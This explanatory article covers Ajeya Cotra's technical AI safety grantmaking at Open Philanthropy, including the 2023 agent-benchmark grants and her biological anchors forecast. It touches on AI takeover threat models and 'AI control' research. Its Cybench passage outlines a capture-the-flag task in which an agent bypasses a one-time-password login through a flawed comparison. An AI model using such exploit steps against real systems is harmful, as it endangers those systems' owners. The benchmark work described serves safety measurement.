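# Ajeya Cotra and technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy

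## What was Cotra's role, and how did she choose grants?

Ajeya Cotra is an AI risk researcher who ran technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, from early 2023 until she began a sabbatical in September 2024. She had already worked there as a researcher for six years, and she returned from the sabbatical as a strategy adviser before leaving in 2025. Her podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, recorded in late 2025, is the fullest account of the period. Documents from the time confirm most of her account but contradict a few of its dates.

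Open Philanthropy advises donors on where to give. It began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, became independent in 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), to causes ranging from malaria to the treatment of farm animals.

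AI safety has been among those causes since 2015, when few philanthropists worked on it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Open Philanthropy started early because of the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, wrote in 2016 that he saw at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years. The central worry is misalignment, which Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes as AI systems pursuing "goals that no one gave them" and harming people in the process. The worst case is an AI takeover, in which such systems gain lasting control against human wishes. Technical AI safety is scientific and engineering research meant to understand or reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A separate team under Luke Muehlhauser handled policy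 work.

### The programme's history and the dates of her role

Daniel Dewey ran the technical programme at first. Catherine Olsson had joined him by about 2019, and by 2020 or 2021 Nick Beckstead was managing them both, plus Asya Bergal for half her time. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead left for other jobs in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones, including a PhD fellowship and a request for proposals (RFP, a public call for projects of a stated kind) that Beckstead had started. When Karnofsky moved on to other work and Bergal went full-time to the team that helps people enter the field, nobody was in charge of the programme.

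By then Cotra had spent six years as a researcher at Open Philanthropy without leading a grant. She had joined in July 2016 as a research analyst, with a Berkeley degree in electrical engineering and computer science. Coefficient Giving's *Ajeya Cotra* lists early projects on housing costs in San Francisco and on whether cage-free systems are better for hens. Her best-known work was the 2020 "biological anchors" report on when transformative AI might arrive. She told 80,000 Hours that Karnofsky wanted this kind of in-depth research, and that under other leaders Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do it.

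The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 changed that. Its founder had financed the FTX Future Fund, a large new source of money for AI safety, with Beckstead as its chief executive. Hundreds of people now had grants that might never arrive, or that creditors might claw back. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and related community-building while it worked out how far to raise its standards, since it had more projects to choose from and less money than a year earlier. On 16 November it published an emergency call, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. People could apply if the Future Fund had not paid them in full, or if they wanted to set its money aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy warned that a sizeable fraction of applications might fail, because it would hold them to the same rising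 standards as everyone else's, with some allowance for the value of continuity.

Cotra volunteered to help with grantmaking and made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, too fast to examine any of them closely. The grants went mostly to academics, often for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) or adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to make them fail).

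Sources differ on when Cotra led the programme. In October 2023 she wrote that she had started grantmaking in October 2022, had soon moved full-time to the FTX cases, and had run "a more normal program area" since late January 2023. Elsewhere that autumn she gave November 2022 as her start, which makes it less clear whether she made any grants before the FTX crash. In the 2025 interview she said she took charge of the whole portfolio in late 2023. She also initially said her first grant was in 2023, then corrected herself. *Ajeya Cotra*, a staff profile by her current employer, METR, dates her leadership of the programme to 2024.

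These dates conflict less than they seem to. She was doing the job from January 2023, and by that October Open Philanthropy was publicly introducing her as its leader on technical AI safety. 2024 is the only year that began with her undisputedly in charge. No source supports a 2021 start. Her predecessors left that year, but she was still a researcher.

### The case for inside views

Cotra had stayed away from the grants partly because she disliked how Open Philanthropy decided on them. She told 80,000 Hours that from 2015 to 2022, it made most decisions using a rule of thumb, which was to back good researchers who cared about AI safety. She thought this was reasonable but unsatisfying. She wanted an inside view, which meant working through the specific case for a research direction instead of relying on a researcher's reputation or on advisers. For an interpretability grant, she wanted to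 explain what technique the research might produce, how that technique would fit into a plan to prevent AI takeover, and why the work had a plausible chance of success.

Cotra's standard for grants came from her research. After some months on a question such as AI timelines, she could usually defend her view in a long argument with critics who were more or less worried than she was. She wanted to be able to defend the grants equally well. If somebody pointed out that interpretability had achieved little in four years, she wanted a better answer than that a funder should support a range of things.

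Cotra herself gave a good argument against working this way. Forming a view on how each line of research fits into the whole problem takes a great deal of talking and writing, and grants don't go out in the meantime. Reasonable people still disagree afterward, so a sensible funder will hedge anyway by letting different advisers direct different parts of the budget. It might as well do that from the start, without forming such a view first.

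She replied that the homework changes the details of the decisions, sometimes with large effects. A grantmaker who has formed views can take a researcher's idea and propose the version that would do the most good. She said there were also vaguer benefits that she might not defend well, and that she liked working this way. Her point about shaping projects seems to be the stronger argument. It applies best to a researcher who has not yet settled on a project, and much less to an established group asking for another two years of funding.

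Cotra settled on a compromise she called a "barbell". She decided fairly quickly on renewals and on requests from people who already knew the organisation, using the old heuristics of track record and concern about takeover. She also planned to develop a few bets and write out the full argument for each. In practice, almost all of that deeper work went into one bet, a request for proposals for benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that test AI agents. Open Philanthropy granted about $25 million through it.

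### What she wanted to fund

Her stated priorities make that bet less surprising. At an online question-and-answer session that Open Philanthropy held for job applicants in October 2023, a programme associate who had joined her team two weeks earlier asked whether she would fund research whose benefit did not depend on an AI company adopting a new alignment technique. Cotra answered that she expected "well over half the value" of the projects funded in 2023 to come from evidence of dangerous capabilities in AI models and demonstrations of misalignment that emerges from normal training. She was forecasting value, not describing how the budget was divided. The idea is that such evidence helps governments and companies decide on countermeasures, or on whether to build larger models at all. She also mentioned "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study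 it, as technical work that can inform policy.

The same new colleague asked whether research outside the AI companies mattered much, given that company researchers have the strongest models, no usage caps and better engineering support. Cotra agreed that the advantage was real but thought many people exaggerated it. Companies cannot hire everyone who could do useful work, so funding outside research adds to the total as long as the results reach companies. They do, and benchmarks are especially likely to, though she admitted that academic projects often have no effect on company practice because their designers ignored practical constraints. Researchers also bring their ideas with them when they join companies, as she said Ethan Perez and Collin Burns had done.

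She added that the audience extends beyond company safety teams, since capability tests and model organisms might affect policy at least as much as they affect work inside the companies. She did not put it this way, but legislators arguably give more weight to a warning about a model when it comes from someone who is not selling it. She conceded that the lack of access hurts some fields more than others. Much interpretability work needs only small models, while scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check, is hard to do without strong ones.

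Universities usually cover a professor's salary, so an academic grant in this field mostly pays for other things, such as an additional student, computing time, engineering help and data labelling. Government research grants often cover only student costs.

She was warier of new organisations. In September 2023 she wrote that seed funding, particularly for young and inexperienced founders, often brought complications that academic grants did not. She therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to do a PhD or change careers. Staffing was part of the problem, because Open Philanthropy had no settled policy on founding research groups and each proposal needed fresh thought from senior people who had no time to give it. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, reports that helping to create new grantees takes far more labour per dollar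 at first but can lead to greater capacity and impact later, which suggests that this caution had a downside.

She had a closer tie to one existing organisation, Redwood Research, which listed her as a board member while she led the grants (*Ajeya Cotra*). Redwood is best known for research on "AI control", ways of using AI systems safely even if they turn out to be untrustworthy. It was a grantee, and Karnofsky had handled its funding personally before she took over. Her board seat was a conflict of interest because a director has duties to the organisation and a grantmaker has duties to the funder. The usual remedy is to have a colleague make decisions about that grantee, but for most of 2023 she had no colleague on her team.

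### The capacity dispute

Until Max Nadeau joined in October 2023, Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical safety grants. By her estimate, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in such grants in 2022, and she had recommended a similar sum by October 2023. Both figures were well above the annual totals of the preceding years, when the programme had more staff. She still thought the giving was far below the level it should eventually reach, and said that more people could "pretty readily" at least double it.

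That September, some people in the field were saying that money for AI safety had become very tight. Cotra replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more but lacked people to assess proposals. She had deliberately held off on open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications. Readers were puzzled that one person assessed the technical proposals, since Open Philanthropy had been in the field for years and had given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI risk.

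In Open Philanthropy's October session, Muehlhauser said that the first technical grantmakers had left and that it had been hard to find technical people who wanted to make grants instead of doing research. Pay was another obstacle because AI companies offered more, and Open Philanthropy had just raised the advertised salaries for these posts. With more than two weeks left in the hiring round, the technical team had 53 applicants, about half as many as the governance team. Eli Rose, who worked on a neighbouring team, added that in past rounds, without the top one to three candidates, Open Philanthropy would often have hired no one. He guessed that the bar had been somewhat too high.

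The staff shortage affected all the teams working on global catastrophic risks. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024), the chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported that these teams' grantmaking grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while their programme staff only doubled. He concluded that the organisation had hired too slowly.

The researcher Ozzie Gooen later complained that Open Philanthropy had provided "surprisingly little funding / support for technical AI safety", with perhaps one full-time grantmaker. Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new team to supplement Cotra's grantmaking, largely agreed. He wrote that grants had been "too bottlenecked" by the number of people available to make them, and that technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But he also reported that when his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were surprised at how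 few excellent projects were ready for funding. If so, extra staff would have had to help create projects, which is slow work and close to what Cotra wanted to do.

Accounts of the 2024 total vary. According to Mox's *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau*, a notice for a November 2025 recruiting event, it was $40 million, and the team was on track for over $130 million in 2025. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, gave roughly $50 million for 2024. The latest figures, from Coefficient Giving in March 2026, are $46 million for 2024 and $157 million across more than 200 grants for 2025.

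The programme more than tripled its spending in the first full year after Cotra stopped running it. Some of that increase must count against her method. She accepted that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice the volume across ten research areas with far less effort. But much else changed at the same time. Favaloro had a team, a broad RFP meant to allocate at least $40 million, and a faster approval process. Coefficient Giving also says that by early 2025 more capable AI models had made experimental safety work easier, so progress was limited mainly by money and talent rather than by a lack of useful research paradigms.

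Berger called the 2024 rate of spending "too slow" and said that Open Philanthropy was now trying to catch up. He attributed the slow pace to difficulty hiring senior staff and to disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, which had made the organisation slow to notice that AI progress was raising the returns to such work. He did not blame Cotra, and both problems were failings of the organisation that began before she took the job. Her approach probably kept grantmaking down further, at a time when Open Philanthropy was not pushing hard to increase it.

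### Isolation and departure

Cotra's own explanation of what went wrong has less to do with money. Karnofsky had been her manager, and they had worked by arguing about the substance of her projects. He stopped running the organisation in 2023, and by October of that year the AI teams no longer reported to him. He later left the organisation, explaining in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his work no longer involved much grantmaking. The remaining leaders were stretched and knew less about AI. Cotra wrote them a long memo in favour of inside-view grantmaking and hoped that they would argue with it. Instead, she told 80,000 Hours, they were somewhat sceptical but said she could do it if she wanted. She felt lonely and did not enjoy running what amounted to a small start-up inside a larger organisation.

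The annual reviews are consistent with this account. Berger wrote in March 2024 that the acting head of the catastrophic-risk teams was "still getting up to speed", and a year later that the organisation had had several interim leaders at once for part of 2024.

She was equally critical of her own management. Her vision was too vague to hire for, because recruits had to be drawn to an idea she had not finished working out. She also struggled with perfectionism. Several people spent part of their time on the benchmark grants, and she thought she might have moved faster alone. This is in tension with her 2023 argument that more staff would quickly lead to more and better grants. She still believed much of her case for the approach, but conceded that her solo attempt at it had been "not a wild success".

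Her sabbatical lasted four months. Berger described the change as a decision to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for transformative AI within a few years, while Cotra spoke of burnout and a poor fit. The two accounts are compatible, but hers explains more. Favaloro took over the portfolio in late 2024, after a search for a senior outsider with extensive technical experience failed.

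Through most of 2025, Cotra advised Emily Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy's president, who took over the AI work that March. Cotra helped review the funder's past grants and their results, and she was much happier in this role because Oehlsen needed the answers. When 80,000 Hours interviewed her, she was on a work trial at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. She then joined METR, where she now works on how people could lose control of advanced AI.

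Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, two other long-serving staff who worked on AI strategy, left the same year. Coefficient Giving has since said that it increasingly needs researchers who can turn big-picture thinking about AI into plans for grants, and that rebuilding such a team may be a priority for 2026.

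## What did the 2023 call for AI agent benchmarks ask for, and what did it produce?

Cotra (2023) announced two calls for research on large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, in *Two New Requests for Proposals* on 10 November 2023. The first was for benchmarks that test LLM agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them act. The second was for almost any other evidence of how such systems would affect the world. Cotra wrote most of both texts. She later told 80,000 Hours that the benchmark call was by far the narrowest and most deeply justified technical request for proposals that Open Philanthropy had issued by then, which makes it the fairest test of her inside-view approach.

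### Why existing tests were not enough

In 2023 some experts predicted that agents would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others thought that hype had exaggerated the models' abilities, and expected a modest effect on a few industries. Open Philanthropy argued in the benchmark RFP that the right approach to safety and regulation depended on which group was correct, and that almost no existing test could help settle the question.

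Most benchmarks asked chatbots self-contained questions, often multiple-choice ones. A few tested agents, but some of these used video games or text adventures, and it is debatable what skill at a game implies about paid work. Most of the others tested simple errands on the web. WebArena, for instance, has 812 tasks, such as cancelling an order or finding the café closest to a university library. An agent that did all of these perfectly might still be unable to do an accountant's job. Open Philanthropy also pointed to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which sceptical and worried experts had made the same predictions about scores on well-known tests, so those scores could not show which group was right.

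Under the RFP's definition, the software in an LLM agent carries out the actions the model selects, returns the results to the model and keeps a history of what has happened. The actions might be clicks in a browser or commands typed into a terminal. A benchmark had to include a set of tasks in which the agent pursues an objective by interacting with an external environment, plus results for at least one agent. The environment could include people. In one example, the agent has to produce a dinner for four on a fixed budget by ordering the ingredients and hiring a human cook.

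Open Philanthropy wanted people to be able to extrapolate from benchmark scores to much larger events. It named the replacement of workers in major professions, destruction on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, and a huge acceleration of research, especially research on AI itself.

### The three criteria

Open Philanthropy prioritized the "three Cs". The first was construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how closely a measurement tracks what it is meant to measure. For example, a survey of life satisfaction is a poor measure of well-being if some people say they are satisfied because they think they should be. In this RFP, Open Philanthropy wanted to measure the near-term impact of agents on the world, so tasks needed to come from real professions and take place in settings as realistic as was practical.

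The hardest tasks also had to be consequential enough that researchers with very different views would agree that an agent able to do them mattered a great deal. An extreme example was telling an AI system to make a million dollars, which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had proposed. In practice, Open Philanthropy was looking for at least one task that would take a typical expert in a common, well-paid profession a few hours or more.

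Finally, scores needed to rise gradually as models improved. Otherwise a benchmark gives little warning, because every agent scores near zero until a new model suddenly passes most of it. Several earlier tests had quickly jumped from below 10% to above 50%, and Open Philanthropy admitted that it was unsure how to prevent this. It suggested partial credit and a graded series of easier tasks. In an early phishing test, for example, an agent built on GPT-4 researched its target and wrote a reasonable email but made an unconvincing fake web page, and a pass-or-fail score would have hidden that partial progress.

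Changing a codebase, one of the RFP's own examples, illustrates how the criteria fit together. An easy task might be altering one feature of a small program, and a hard one refactoring a large program, which means reorganising its code without changing what it does. For construct validity, an applicant could take the tasks from real projects and give the agent the same files, terminal and tests that a programmer would have. The large refactoring would be the consequential task, since it could occupy an experienced engineer for hours or days. To make the scale continuous, the applicant could add tasks of intermediate length and record how many tests still passed, or how often a person had to step in. The benchmark might then show that an agent finishes half-hour tasks reliably and gets about halfway through three-hour ones, which is much more useful for forecasting than knowing that it failed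 the refactoring.

To get these qualities, Open Philanthropy would accept benchmarks that were expensive, hard to reproduce exactly or dependent on human graders. Ten or twenty tasks could be enough. It excluded projects whose main aim was to build better agents, tests of plain chatbots, tests of whether models refuse harmful requests or have good values, and tools for beneficial uses. Grants would run from $0.3 million to $3 million over six months to two years. Open Philanthropy cited a task suite from METR as a good example and disclosed that METR had begun inside the Alignment Research Center, which Cotra's husband, Paul Christiano, had founded. METR's team could not apply because of this connection.

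### What the money paid for

Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024 after granting $25 million. The largest grant in the table below went to Stanford for a benchmark of agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks (Good Ventures, *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*). A second Stanford grant was to test whether agents can come up with research ideas (Longterm Wiki, *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*). The twelve grants in the table total $13.6 million, a little over half of the $25 million.

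| Recipient and project lead | Subject of the benchmark | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | Cyberattack | $2,937,000 | Good Ventures |
| New York University (Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He) | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | Good Ventures |
| Center for Open Science | Evaluating, replicating and doing scientific research | $1,700,000 | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | Speeding up AI research | $1,052,500 | Good Ventures |
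| Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | Ideas for machine-learning research | $880,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | AI research and development | $863,143 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | Hacking | $800,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Boston University (Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster) | Academic machine-learning research | $756,396 | Good Ventures |
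| Carnegie Mellon University (Graham Neubig) | Web-based office work | $547,452 | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge in America (Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke) | Data science | $517,693 | Good Ventures |
| Matthew Kenney | Speeding up AI research | $397,350 | Open Philanthropy |

Cyber benchmarks received $5.8 million of this money and benchmarks of AI research received $3.9 million. Only about $2.1 million went to ordinary software, office and data work, although Open Philanthropy had listed the replacement of workers in large professions first. Narayanan, one of the recipients, is a prominent sceptic of predictions of explosive AI progress, and Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it would be powerful if someone like him looked at the data and changed his mind.

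Cotra also gave feedback on at least one project that Open Philanthropy funded, *ML Research Benchmark* (2024), according to its acknowledgements.

The best-known result is *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), from Liang's group at Stanford. *Cybench* uses 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams exploit a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a secret string called the flag. It rates each task's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it took, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This difficulty scale does not depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

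One of the tasks is a login page protected by one-time passwords. The files given to the agent reveal a username and password, and a careless comparison in the code lets an attacker bypass the one-time check. The agent types commands into a Linux machine, reads the output and tries again until it submits an answer. To give partial credit, Zhang and colleagues also split each task into questions, such as which file contains the credentials and what kind of value defeats the check. GPT-4o answered four of the five questions on this task correctly, including the flag, for a score of 0.8.

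Without those questions as guidance, none of the eight models they tested in 2024 solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. Most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded, so human solving time was a good predictor of difficulty for the models. It is less clear how much credit Open Philanthropy can take for this. The Stanford grant dates from July 2024 and the paper from August, so most of the work on the first version must have come before the grant, unless Open Philanthropy had promised the money earlier.

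*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), from Neubig's group at Carnegie Mellon, tests agents on office work. It simulates a small software firm with a code repository, shared files, a project tracker and a chat system. Another language model plays the agent's colleagues. The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, finance and similar work, and some require the agent to ask the right colleague for information missing from the instructions.

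Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points, and the score is

0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three points out of four gets 0.375, and one that earns all four gets 1. The best of the twelve models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, completed 30.3% of tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Those two figures imply that it earned about 48% of the available points on the average task, so it often made real progress on work that it could not finish.

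Both groups kept qualities that Open Philanthropy had been willing to give up. Their benchmarks have dozens of tasks, run in self-contained environments, and mostly use automatic scoring. Xu and colleagues also mainly chose tasks with well-defined goals. These choices make a benchmark easier for others to use but leave out much of the messiness of real work. Xu and colleagues warned readers not to infer from the scores that AI could take over whole jobs.

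The companion call was broader and attracted much less interest. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* suggested randomised trials of whether AI makes workers more productive, opinion polls, interviews with people deploying agents in companies, and expert forecasts. The call closed in May 2024 after Open Philanthropy had made $2 million in grants, though Cotra remembered the total as $2–3 million. She thought interest was low because good measures other than benchmarks are hard to find.

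Of the projects from that call, she is most excited about LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. She says 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) answer detailed questions about the next six months, year and five years. Some questions are about benchmark scores, while others are about, for example, whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI, or whether an AI will be able to plan a real event. Participants also explain how their forecasts follow from their longer-run views, so that people can check over time whose view of the world is proving more accurate. LEAP comes closer than any single benchmark to addressing the disagreement behind the two RFPs.

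### How long the benchmarks lasted

A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it, so their scores no longer show which is better. Cotra had guessed that the benchmarks she funded would be about halfway to saturation by the end of 2024 and reach it in 2026. About a year after the launch, she wrote that progress on Cybench and several similar tests was almost twice as fast as she had expected, and that they seemed on track to saturate by early 2025. A reader disagreed about Cybench. In government tests of OpenAI's o1 model, the models tested had failed all ten attempts at almost every task that took humans longer than 40 minutes.

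The reader was right, and Cotra's original guess turned out better than her revision. Cybench could separate the strongest models until early 2026. AI World reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the tasks when it had 30 tries at each, and that Anthropic then called the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". Claude Mythos Preview later solved every task Anthropic ran (35 of the 40) on the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the technical report for the model). In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlights newer cyber tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

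In the meantime, the British and American AI safety institutes used Cybench and LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, as Coefficient Giving noted in a 2025 RFP. Helping governments test models before release is close to what Cotra had hoped this kind of work would do.

### The worry about speeding up AI

Benchmarks can also speed up AI development, by revealing a profitable use that attracts investment or by giving researchers a target to improve against. Cotra told other safety researchers that she expected the work to shorten the time until superhuman AI. She thought the benefits for policy outweighed this, and that if powerful AI was close, good tests would convince more people of it.

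She also worried about the "unilateralist's curse": when any one of many people can take a risky step alone, it tends to happen if the most optimistic of them favours it, even if the rest think it is a mistake. She therefore surveyed the field before launching the RFPs. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), she reported writing to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on extinction-level AI risk for several years, of whom 30 replied. Eleven were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Eleven of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn.

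Cotra chose the sample, and the respondents who agreed to be named include Christiano, her colleague Muehlhauser and her predecessor Beckstead. But the result does not depend much on who replied. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, there would have been 18 opponents out of 47. A bigger limitation is that everyone she asked already worked on AI risk, so the survey could show only that people in her own field would not have stopped her.

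In his written answer, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that tests could create a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once they revealed a dangerous model. He would have preferred immediate hard limits on capabilities. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive but said it depended on how the money was spent. Spending $5 million to train a frontier model on a variety of games seemed bad to him, but spending under $1 million on small adjustments to existing models was probably fine. Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher, was more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities than about tests of general usefulness, because the former do less to advance AI overall.

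Uesato's distinction suggests that the cyber grants were easier to defend than the grants for AI research benchmarks, since an AI company would badly want a model that scores well on those benchmarks. But the benchmarks also measure the ability Open Philanthropy most needed to know about, because automated AI research could speed up everything else.

Public criticism focused on different grants. In July 2024, defun (2024) objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two had gone to professors who build agents. Narasimhan at Princeton, who describes building intelligent agents as his goal, received $1,045,620. Neubig, who received $547,452, co-founded All Hands AI, which makes an open-source agent for software development.

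Max Nadeau had partly answered this in a webinar when the calls opened. He said grantees would need a capable agent to show what existing models could do, but he expected most of the effort to go into measurement. In a reply to the post, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt said a funder can reasonably pay for the helpful part of someone's work, particularly when it is as easy to check as a benchmark. He thought developers looking for a target would mostly have found a comparable one anyway. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants because he suspected that most projects like these are underwhelming.

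The critic is right about the facts of the Carnegie Mellon benchmark. Xu and colleagues ran every model through OpenHands, the agent from Neubig's company, so the project also gave that product a demanding test. But the company was already developing the agent, and the group needed some agent to produce scores. The grant probably helped OpenHands a little, but that is a much weaker criticism than saying it paid for the agent's development.

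### What the first call left undone

By February 2025 Open Philanthropy had launched another RFP, this time for capability evaluations relevant to global catastrophes. It wrote in the RFP that some existing benchmarks were already saturated or close to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. The benchmarks also had gaps. Cybench measures skills that a dangerous hacker would need, but not the ability to discover the rare, previously unknown flaws that elite attackers use.

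Such a test can help rule out a danger when the score is low, but a high score does not establish that the danger is real. The funder now wanted benchmarks that could "rule in" serious risks, so it raised the difficulty from tasks that take a typical expert a few hours to tasks that challenge the world's best experts and take them days or longer.

The new RFP also covered two problems that more benchmarks cannot fix. Researchers could not predict how much a model would improve with better prompting, tools or further training, so a test result could quickly become out of date. Outside evaluators already had trouble getting enough access to companies' models, and tighter security would make this worse. Cost is also a problem. One speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* agreed that benchmarks get more expensive as the tasks get more impressive, but expected people to keep paying as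 long as they cared enough about the answers.

By late 2025 Cotra had come to expect less from benchmarks. She told 80,000 Hours that they consistently overestimate real-world performance because their tasks are clean and contained, unlike the messy, open-ended world. She expected each generation of benchmarks to saturate and be replaced by a harder one. In 2023 she had hoped that high scores would sway sceptics, but now even a perfect score on every existing benchmark would not have convinced her that a model could take over the world. She wanted evidence from actual use instead, above all whether AI companies were making discoveries faster than before, which she called "a very late but also very clear signal".

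## Did her biological anchors report shape what was funded?

Three years before the benchmark calls, Cotra had tried to calculate how soon powerful AI would arrive. She wrote the forecast between May 2019 and July 2020, after discussions with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic). *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) set a demanding standard for transformative AI (TAI), which had to make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as before, or roughly 20–30% a year.

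### How the forecast works

Cotra reasoned that transformative AI becomes possible once somebody can afford to train a large enough model. She measured training in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). She estimated how many FLOP the training would take and how many a developer could buy in each future year. Nobody had trained such a model, so she based the first estimate on six "anchors" from biology.

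The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by a thousand, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She also assigned less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since one of them would probably have built transformative AI if that were enough. This raised the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

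The estimate based on evolution is at the other extreme. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral creatures were alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm (10,000 FLOP per second). Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The other four anchors start from a model that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of its own experience, ten times her figure for the brain. For these she used the formula

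training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P⁰·⁸,

where F is the FLOP per second of experience and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. H is the "effective horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether the model is doing well. The rest of the formula, 1,700 × P⁰·⁸, is the number of such stretches of experience that training requires.

The horizon length, H, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately. But she expected transformative AI to need the human ability to learn new skills quickly. Evolution had selected for that ability over generations, which suggested a horizon of months or years. Developers might shorten it by having people rate each step, or by building long chains of reasoning out of short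 ones. She therefore used separate anchors for short, medium and long horizons. The genome anchor also uses the long horizon, but with only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome.

| Anchor | Median FLOP required in 2020 | Weight | Better algorithms halve the requirement every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years |
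| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years |
| Medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years |
| Long horizon (about 1 year) | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. In that case, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

For the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP when F is 10¹⁶, H is 32,000 seconds and P is 3 × 10¹⁴. Cotra combined a range of values for each quantity instead of using single figures, and her median was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

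A developer can afford the training once

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ 2020 requirement ÷ algorithmic progress since 2020.

For 2025, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That makes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten million times less than required. She expected spending to double every two years until it reached 1% of the leading economy's output, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms could cut the requirement by at most a factor of a thousand. At those rates, a developer in 2040 could buy about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP but would need 3 × 10³¹. By then algorithmic progress has reached its limit and spending soon does too, so cheaper hardware closes the remaining gap in about 2044.

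Across all the anchors, Cotra estimated roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, as she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Under other settings, her estimate for 2036 ranged from 2% (conservative) to 45% (aggressive), according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

In the 2022 update, she moved her median earlier, to about 2040. She was now using a lower and more specific bar, AI that could automate much of AI research and so speed up later progress. Short training horizons also seemed more plausible to her, because models were improving without the long-horizon training she had thought they might need. And the 2020 model had left out a feedback loop in which useful AI products attract more money and research.

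### Yudkowsky's objection

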